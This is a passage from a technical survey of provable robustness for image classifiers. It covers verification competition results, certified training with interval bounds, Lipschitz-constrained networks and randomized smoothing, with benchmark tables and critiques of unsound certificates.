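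| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit (seconds) | Proved / refuted / total, 2026 | Solved, 2026 | Solved, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 | 418 / 662 / 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 | 139 / 47 / 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 1,200 on average | 18 / 0 / 18 | 100% | 100% |
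| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 3.6 million | 100 | 139 / 38 / 200 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 (CORA) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 | 25 / 127 / 180 | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 127 / 33 / 200 | 80.0% | 64.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 | 0 / 36 / 45 | 80.0% | 95.6% |
| Networks trained to be certifiable | – | 360 on average | 27 / 11 / 60 | 63.3% | – |
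| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 | 123 / 0 / 200 | 61.5% | 62.5% |

The overall figure of 93.8% can mislead. Nearly a third of all instances come from the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs and one hidden layer. An instance also counts as solved if a tool finds a counterexample. On the traffic signs, all 36 solved instances were counterexamples, and no tool proved any prediction robust. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could verify, so the shares there understate what the tools could do on a random sample.

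The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its size than on how many neurons the allowed changes can push across a bend, since only those neurons need approximating or splitting. α,β-CROWN answered every question about a network with 138 million parameters but failed on 77 questions about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. There were only 18 questions about the large network, and they ranged from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Transformers also contain operations, such as multiplying two changing quantities, that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

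SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack and then CROWN with adjustable slopes, without any splitting. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%, but only 544 of these were proofs, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN produced. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it found almost as many counterexamples as the best tools but no proofs. Those two sets deliberately excluded instances that plain CROWN could prove, and adjusting the slopes did not prove any of the remaining ones within the time limit.

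### What stayed unsolved

α,β-CROWN left 209 instances without a correct answer, and 199 of them came from the six sets of image classifiers in the lower part of the table. The transformers account for the largest share. The allowed change there was one grey level, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and the two networks classified only about 60% of unchanged pictures correctly.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is a poor test of it. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image for which they could find an adversarial example, so a faulty tool that always answered "robust" would probably have scored the same. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Some disputed answers in these competitions depend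 on rounding errors.

Results improved unevenly from 2025 to 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in that year's main track, or 95.4%. The overall share was lower in 2026 because the benchmarks were harder, but on the same sixteen benchmarks it rose to 96.5%. The individual instances changed between the two years, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the rise on CIFAR-100 from 129 to 160 of 200 is too large to be chance. Results on transformers hardly changed. On traffic signs, the number of instances solved fell from 43 to 36, all of them by finding counterexamples, as no tool proved robustness there in either year.

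A high score on a single benchmark can mislead. In 2025 the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, far more than any other tool, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs were wrong. Kaulen and colleagues penalised 19 of them under one of their two scoring schemes.

The competition samples at most a few hundred images per network, while certified accuracy requires an answer for every image in a test set. Ladner and colleagues also give results for the full test sets of six networks trained to be certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, or 5%. The worst case was a wide CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, with 85.37% clean accuracy and 60.28% certified accuracy. The verifier could not decide 14.33% of the images, so true robust accuracy is between 60.28%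 and 74.61%. Run one after another, the failed attempts on this network would take more than 16 days. All six networks were trained to make proofs easier, and Salman and colleagues noted that exact solvers are much slower on networks without such training.

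## Training networks whose robustness can be proved

A better verifier helps little if the network wasn't trained to be verifiable. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) gave a verifier up to 600 seconds per image on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the network kept 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its certified accuracy on the first 500 test images was 0.0%. At 2/255, the figures were 73.3% and 1.2%. Networks trained only for accuracy have almost no robustness to prove at 8/255, because attacks succeed on nearly every image.

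The proofs fail because the bounds widen so quickly from layer to layer. With interval bounds, the half-width of a neuron's range is the sum of its inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, weights of about 0.05 in size, half of them negative, are normal at the start of training. If each input to such a network can change by up to 0.01, the first layer's neurons have ranges of ±0.5. Each ReLU halves the width of ranges centred on zero, but they still grow to ±12.5 in the second layer and about ±310 in the third, while the neurons' real values stay near 1. Linear bounds grow more slowly, but neither ordinary nor adversarial training optimises a network to keep them narrow.

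The two main remedies are to train the network to have narrow ranges, which is the usual approach for ℓ∞ changes, and to build it so that no layer can magnify a change, which works best for ℓ2 changes.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training makes the verifier's bounds part of the training objective. For each training picture, the program computes an interval lower bound on the true category's lead over each rival, then applies the usual loss as if those worst-case leads were the real ones. This gives an upper bound on the loss that any attack could cause:

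loss under a known attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss on the interval bounds

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed inputs that an attack finds, but the worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations can stay high. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training lowers an upper bound on that worst-case loss. Once the bound is small enough, the interval calculation itself proves the prediction robust. Computing the bound takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network, one for the centres of the intervals and one for their half-widths, and gradient descent can minimise it like any other loss.

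Training at the full radius from the start is unstable because the ranges are so wide. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain that the original method therefore raised the radius from zero over hundreds of passes through the data. Meanwhile it minimised

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × loss on the interval bounds

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Later versions start from smaller weights and need fewer passes.

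Keeping the ranges narrow lowers accuracy. It requires small absolute weights, which penalises neurons that add up many faint values. Some of these sums are fragile, and a robust classifier has to give them up anyway. But the intervals also include changes that would cancel in a later layer, so the network probably loses some robust patterns as well.

### Why loose bounds often train better

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that all the recent leading methods of certified training rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), the loosest bound in common use. For a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 1, IBP encloses the graph in a box with four times the area of the triangle that tighter methods use. The reliance on IBP is surprising because a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss, and so ought to be better to minimise.

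De Palma attributes this to interval bounds being relatively smooth and continuous, which makes them easier to optimise. A common version of CROWN, by contrast, gives a ReLU's lower line slope 1 if the input range extends further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise. If a small weight update moves the range from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the lowest output that the line allows drops from 0 to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0. Gradients don't capture such jumps, which is a problem over the many updates that training requires.

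Looser bounds are not always better, however. CROWN-IBP bounds the inner layers with intervals and the final output with CROWN's lines, then moves towards pure intervals during training. Kaulen and colleagues found that at a radius of 8/255 it did well only if it ended with almost pure intervals, whereas at 2/255 it did better if it kept more of the tighter bound. This may be because fewer ReLUs have a range that crosses zero when the radius is smaller. Networks trained with tight bounds can also represent more functions, so some researchers are trying to smooth the loss instead of loosening the bound.

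### Mixing attacks with bounds

Newer methods combine adversarial and certified training. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss on the interval bounds

Suppose there are two categories, and the true one leads by 1 under the best attack found but by −2 according to the interval bound. The usual loss, ln(1 + e^(−lead)), is then 0.31 for the attack and 2.13 for the bound, and giving the bound a weight of α = 0.5 makes the mixture 1.22. De Palma used α = 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255. Even a weight of 0.004 has a strong effect when the intervals are wide. A bound of −1,000 has a loss of 1,000, which adds 4 to the total, about thirteen times the attack's loss of 0.31.

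SABR computes interval bounds over only part of the allowed region. It finds an adversarial example by projected gradient descent and places a small box at or near it, within the region. The box's half-width is a fraction τ of the region's radius. For a radius of 8/255, De Palma set τ to 0.7, which gives a half-width of 5.6 grey levels. For 2/255 he set it to 0.01, so the box was almost a single point.

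Both mixtures can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss no longer proves robustness, and a complete verifier has to check the trained network image by image. In return, the network can keep patterns that branch and bound can certify but intervals are too loose to certify. Verification can take longer than training. De Palma's CIFAR-10 network for perturbations of up to 2/255 trained in about four and a half hours and needed an estimated 30 hours of verification.

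He also tried to recover some of the accuracy of adversarial training. His method, CC-Dist, mixes the leads instead of the losses and adds a term that pulls the network's last hidden layer towards that of an adversarially trained "teacher". The verifier could prove almost nothing about the teacher, but using it at 2/255 still raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%.

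### How much accuracy a proof costs

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The rows for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from Kaulen and colleagues, who searched automatically for good training settings and so improved on many published results. The other rows come from De Palma, whose certified figures for adversarial training cover only 500 images per test set.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
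|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.23% / 1.2% | 78.16% / 0.0% | 47.18% / 17.4% |
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

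The mixtures are clearly better than pure IBP on both measures at the smaller radii, but at 8/255 they improve only clean accuracy. A 2021 version of IBP already had 34.97% certified accuracy at 8/255, and five years of work on ordinary ReLU networks has added less than a percentage point to that.

Making a network certifiable at that radius mainly lowers its clean accuracy. CC-Dist's clean accuracy is 23 points below that of an adversarially trained network of the same design, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only about five points lower (36.40% against 41.62%). CC-Dist's true robust accuracy must lie between the 35.05% that is proved and the 36.40% measured under AutoAttack, whereas the adversarially trained network's could be almost anything up to 41.62%.

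All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field usually choose their training settings by looking at the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on held-out training pictures instead, every method did worse at 2/255. Some of that drop may have come from training on fewer pictures.

Larger datasets remain difficult. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 28.62% clean accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255, while an adversarially trained network of the same design reached 40.30% clean accuracy.

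### A certificate from two scores

SortNet has the best certified accuracy at 8/255 without relying on interval training. Its design fixes the Lipschitz constant at 1, so no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. The same idea works especially well for ℓ2 changes, where the certificate depends only on the network's two highest scores.

Suppose a network's list of scores has Lipschitz constant L, so that an input change δ moves the list by a distance of at most L‖δ‖₂. To change the prediction, an attacker must lower the top score by some amount a and raise a rival's by some amount b until they meet. The lead shrinks by a + b, while the list moves by at least √(a² + b²). For a given distance, a + b is largest when a = b, and it is then √2 times the distance. The lead can therefore shrink by no more than √2·L·‖δ‖₂, and the prediction cannot change within a radius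 of

(top score − second score) / (√2·L)

If L is 1 and the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. In the worst case, each score moves by 0.25 and they meet at 1.75. Researchers usually report CIFAR-10 results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. This prediction would count as certified at the two smaller radii. The proof takes a single pass through the network, with no search.

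A large lead doesn't show that a prediction is robust unless L is also known, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the lead and L by ten. In a CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network led by 10.2 but lost that lead within a distance of about 0.07. On the same picture, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

A network can satisfy a limit on L with scores that barely differ, which would make the certified radii too small to be useful, so the training loss must also reward a large lead for the true category. One common method subtracts √2·L·ε from the true category's score before computing the loss, which pushes the network towards a lead large enough to certify radius ε. A newer version adjusts the required lead to the closest competing category in each picture, instead of requiring the same lead over every category.

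### Layers that preserve length

Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the layers' separate Lipschitz constants, which usually gives a value for L far above the network's true constant. Each layer's constant measures how much it stretches the direction it stretches most, and that direction is rarely the same for consecutive layers. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their constants is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

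Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing the input's length, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. A chain of such layers also has a constant of exactly 1, so the product bound is exact.

The activation functions between layers should preserve the length of a change too. A ReLU never stretches a change, but it erases any change among negative values, so over many layers the scores become less sensitive than the limit allows. Designers often replace it with a function that sorts the values in pairs or takes the absolute value of some of them.

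Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix W orthogonal. The simplest of three ways to deal with this is to add a penalty to the loss that grows with the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix. The penalty only brings W close to orthogonal, so the certificate needs a safe upper bound on how much W can stretch a vector, and some popular estimates are too low.

Parameterization trains an unconstrained matrix θ and turns it into an orthogonal one with a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ), so the constraint holds whatever values θ takes. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this formula gives a rotation, and θ sets its angle. However, training has to evaluate the formula for every layer at every step, and convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter at every position in a picture) often require a conversion to frequencies and back.

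Manifold optimisation starts with an orthogonal weight matrix W and changes only the update, so that W stays orthogonal. The program removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then multiplies W by a small rotation in the remaining direction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation enough to use this method on very large networks. It calculates the rotation from only the first few terms of the series for the matrix exponential, which are accurate enough because large networks learn in small steps. Errors still add up, so the program replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the data. Without that correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about a percentage point.

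LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that handles each channel separately, and wraps around at the picture's edges, preserves length only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, dividing them among four directions, and the learning happens in the orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

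### Why standard attention breaks the bound

Transformers are built around attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token (one item in the input, such as a patch of a picture) with a weighted average of all the tokens, and calculates the weights from products of the tokens. If there are three tokens, the single numbers 0, t and −t, and the layer's learned weights all equal 1, the first token's output is 0. Moving that token slightly moves its output about 1/3 + 2t²/3 times as far, which is 67 times when t is 10 and 6,667 times when t is 100.

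Pixel values are limited, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on images, but it can be very large. Researchers have replaced attention's dot products with distances or scaled similarities, for which bounds exist. Even so, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. One alternative is to leave the network unchanged and average its answers over noisy copies of the input, which also limits how fast the averaged answer can change.

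### Larger networks and generated data

AOL is an older design with nearly orthogonal layers, and the later BRONet has orthogonal layers. On CIFAR-10, the newer LipNeXt improves on BRONet, but extra training images make a bigger difference than the choice of network. These images come from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
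|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
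| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated data, the larger LipNeXt network was more accurate on clean pictures but had lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated pictures raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii, and its clean accuracy by 3.2 points. The gain was largest at the largest radius, which fits the theory that robust learning needs more examples as the radius grows. With the generated pictures, doubling the network's size improved every measure.

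Certified accuracy is still far below the accuracy measured under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 87.28% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% even at a slightly smaller radius of 0.42. Some of that gap may arise because LipNeXt is more robust than its certificate proves.

### The gap on ImageNet

Poor results on ImageNet have long been the main criticism of Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for two radii, so the two sets of figures below come from different networks.

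| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean / certified, radius 36/255 | Clean / certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

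At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 8 points more than LiResNet and has more than twice its clean accuracy. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt certifies 3.6 points more than BRONet trained without generated data, but only half a point more than BRONet trained with it, despite having about 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt might also gain from generated data on ImageNet, but the study does not test this. Its clearer advantage is that it trains quickly for its size. On comparable hardware, one pass through the data took 17.8 minutes for the 2-billion-parameter network and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

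Larger versions keep improving, though slowly. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet categories at radius 1, doubling the number of parameters by widening the layers raised certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points each time, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off up to a billion parameters. Adding depth stopped helping at around 64 layers. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at 36/255. If every further doubling added 0.9 points, gaining another ten would take a network about 2,000 times larger.

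These radii are also small. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change about 1,300 of the 150,528 colour values by one grey level each. A radius of 1 allows about 65,000 such changes.

The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has 91.0% accuracy on unchanged pictures. LipNeXt is 34 points less accurate when trained for the smaller radius and 50 points less accurate when trained for the larger one. By comparison, adversarial training without proofs lowered the accuracy of ImageNet networks of the same architecture by about 8.5 points on average, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

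## Certifying by a vote over noisy copies of the input

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the category with the most votes. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with networks of any size or design, including transformers, for which Lipschitz bounds work poorly. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, which researchers call the smoothed classifier, and not to the underlying network, which may remain as easy to fool as before.

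In 2019, Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method as a provable defence and used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but the radii they certified were smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the largest radius that can be certified from the votes alone.

### From votes to a radius

The program makes each noisy copy by adding an independent random number to every input value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A category's true share is the probability that the network picks it for a random noisy copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the category with the largest true share. Nobody can compute these shares exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them in two rounds.

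A first round of 100 noisy copies picks the likely winner. A second round, typically of 100,000 fresh copies, counts that category's votes, and a standard statistical formula turns the count into a lower bound p on its true share. The copies have to be fresh because a category that came first in one sample may owe some of its lead there to luck. If p is above one half, the program returns the category with the radius

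R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If p is one half or less, the program abstains.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to "cat". With an error rate of 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius about 0.63.

### Why the radius follows

An attacker who changes the input by δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. When δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. To find out how much it can change, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that would give "cat" a share p of the vote around x, and asked which would give it the smallest share around x + δ.

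That classifier answers "cat" at the points that are most typical of the old cloud compared with the new one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this comparison depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so that a share p of the old cloud falls on the "cat" side. The attack moves the centre towards it by ‖δ‖₂, which leaves "cat" with a share of

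Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the radius R.

The same linear classifier shows that the radius is tight. It would produce the observed votes, yet a change slightly longer than R makes "cat" lose, so no method that uses only the votes can certify a larger radius. A real network may withstand larger changes, but proving this requires information about the network's inner workings. The proof needs no assumptions about the network, which is why the method scales well.

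### How slowly the radius grows

Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about the true share. If all n votes go to one category and the error rate is α, the lower bound on that share is α^(1/n). The table uses α = 0.001.

| Votes, all for one category | Lower bound on the true share | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
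| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

If a program gives the same answer to every input, no change to the input can alter that answer, but 100,000 votes would still certify the program only to a radius of 1.91. A million votes would increase the radius by just 0.26.

Reaching a large radius takes less computation with more noise, since R is proportional to σ, but the noise makes the pictures harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has a length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify. Ordinary networks classify such noisy pictures poorly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5 gave 0.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 41.4% for a network trained on noisy pictures.

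### Error rates and abstention

An error rate of 0.001 means the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large for that input. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rules the method out for security-critical uses, and that a lower rate would take significantly more noisy copies. The increase is smaller than this suggests. With a unanimous vote, cutting the error rate from 0.001 to 0.000001 at the same radius takes exactly twice as many copies. Making the same cut with the number of copies fixed at 100,000 reduces the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to the error rate.

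A harder problem is that the certificate describes the true vote shares, while a working system has to decide from a limited number of votes. An attack within the radius cannot make another category the true winner, but it can push the winner's share down to just over one half. A small vote then can't separate the two leading categories, so the program abstains, which can be as harmful as a mistake when the system has to act.

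This is mainly a danger near the edge of the radius. In the "cat" example, a change half as long as the certified radius of 0.63 leaves "cat" with a true share of at least 74%, and 100 votes would usually be enough to detect that majority. On unattacked ImageNet pictures at σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained 12% of the time with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

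### Removing the noise first

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier, so that the classifier needed no retraining. The certificate still holds because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier as one network. But the denoisers were too weak for good results. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 33%, compared with 49% for the noise-trained network of Cohen and colleagues.

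In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove noise of many strengths, each corresponding to a numbered step. The program finds the step that matches σ, rescales the noisy picture to suit the model, and runs the model once to estimate the clean picture. An ordinary classifier then labels that estimate, and the label counts as one vote.

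A single step worked better than the usual sequence of many steps, each of which adds a little fresh noise. The longer process produced sharper pictures, but with invented details that sometimes belonged to another category. A more advanced sampler that adds no fresh noise beat the single step on CIFAR-10, but it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each work reports its best noise level for each radius.

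| Work | Test images | Votes per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues (January 2025) | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (September 2025) | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

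Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report the highest figures in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They searched for the noise that the denoiser handled worst and fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. In their comparison, this method scored 74%, 64% and 40%, while the 2022 method with a fine-tuned classifier scored 68%, 59% and 39%. They used only 100 test images, so the improvement amounts to six, five and one images, and a score of 64% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

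*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) also reports a gain over the 2022 method, but measures it against its own version of that method, which used a different classifier and reached only 41.4% at radius 1. Its results are higher than the originally published figures at radius 2 and lower at the two smaller radii. In Lin and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the best method that still counted real votes reached 58.9% at radius 0.5 and 50.1% at radius 1.

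Even the lower of these recent figures far exceed those of Lipschitz networks. At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt network certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures, with 41.0% clean accuracy, while the smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3%, with 77.1% clean accuracy.

A working system would have to use one noise level, though, and no single level achieves all the figures in a table row. With 10,000 votes, a σ of 0.25 cannot certify a radius beyond about 0.80, so a radius of 2 needs much more noise. At σ = 1, the classifier of Carlini and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 29.5% at radius 2, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 50.0% instead of 71.1%, and its clean accuracy was 60.0%. Without noise or votes, the classifier was right on 88.6% of pictures.

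### The cost of one decision

A Lipschitz network certifies a prediction in one pass, while smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. On a newer processor, Lei and colleagues measured 3 minutes 52 seconds for the diffusion method with 10,000 votes, and over 52 minutes for a variant that denoises each copy repeatedly.

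Voting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 votes, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues answered in 0.15 seconds and was right on 65% of ImageNet pictures. A maker could therefore certify a set of test pictures in advance and use small votes in operation, but the certificates would cover only the test pictures, and certifying each new decision would still require the full vote.

Certifying by such a vote is slowest on small devices. Lin and colleagues needed 691 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture with a compact network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

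Smoothing takes even more computation when a system has to label every pixel, as a driving system might do to separate road from pavement. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, cite a smoothing method that took 1,204 seconds per street scene. Such methods also have to allow for the chance of error at every pixel. A 1,024 × 1,024 picture has about a million pixels, so an error rate of 0.001 for each pixel could produce about a thousand false certificates. Massena and colleagues' Lipschitz network computes its certificates for pictures of this size in less than 0.1 seconds.

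One legitimate way to make smoothing faster is to train a single network to do the work of both denoiser and classifier in one pass. Lei and colleagues did this and cut the time for 10,000 votes to 6 seconds. Using the usual 100,000 votes took 53 seconds and raised certified accuracy by at most one percentage point at radii 0.5, 1 and 2.

Another approach is to stop the vote early. Stopping an ordinary vote as soon as the count looks good would raise the error rate above the stated one, because each check is another chance for a lucky count to pass. Voracek's method, published in 2024, avoids this by using confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often the program checks them. Lin and colleagues found that it cut the time per ImageNet picture from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy. Both approaches still count the real votes of the network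 in use, so the proof applies unchanged.

### Replacing the votes with an approximation

Lin and colleagues' Laplace-Bridged Smoothing avoids nearly all the passes. It runs the network once and uses gradients at the unaltered picture to estimate how noise would spread the scores, treating the network as linear. It then replaces this estimate with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of shares that add to 1. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, treats them as votes and puts the result into the usual formula for R. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture instead of 9.8, and on the Raspberry Pi it was up to 494 times faster than real voting.

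Lin and colleagues do not establish their claim that the method preserves the formal guarantee. The confidence bound covers random error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes, which drawing more samples would not reduce. A theorem in the study limits part of this difference when the scores vary little, but the limit contains a constant that the procedure never computes or subtracts. The theorem also omits the error from treating the network as linear. That error could be large, since noise at σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by a distance of about 28.

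The paper's own results suggest that the difference is large. At σ = 0.5, a certificate of radius 0.5 requires the winning category to have a true share of at least 84%. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, real voting found such a share for the correct category on 0.8% of test pictures, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported one on 81.1%. Real voting with 100,000 copies measures shares to within about half a percentage point, so sampling error can't explain the gap. If both figures describe the same network, about four in five test pictures received a certificate that the real votes contradict.

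The certificates can't apply to the unsmoothed network either. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 0.0% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5. Lin and colleagues themselves point out that an earlier fast method, which trains a second network to predict the vote counts, also lacks a formal guarantee. Approximations like these might help choose which pictures to certify, but the certificate has to come from real votes or a proven limit on the approximation error.

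### The dimension barrier for ℓ∞

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, and converting it to ℓ∞ is costly for large inputs. If an attacker may change each of d input values by up to ε, the whole change can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every ℓ∞ change up to

ε = R / √d

The tightness result means that the votes under Gaussian noise alone cannot certify a larger ℓ∞ region, because the worst-case linear classifier could have its boundary just beyond a corner of the region.

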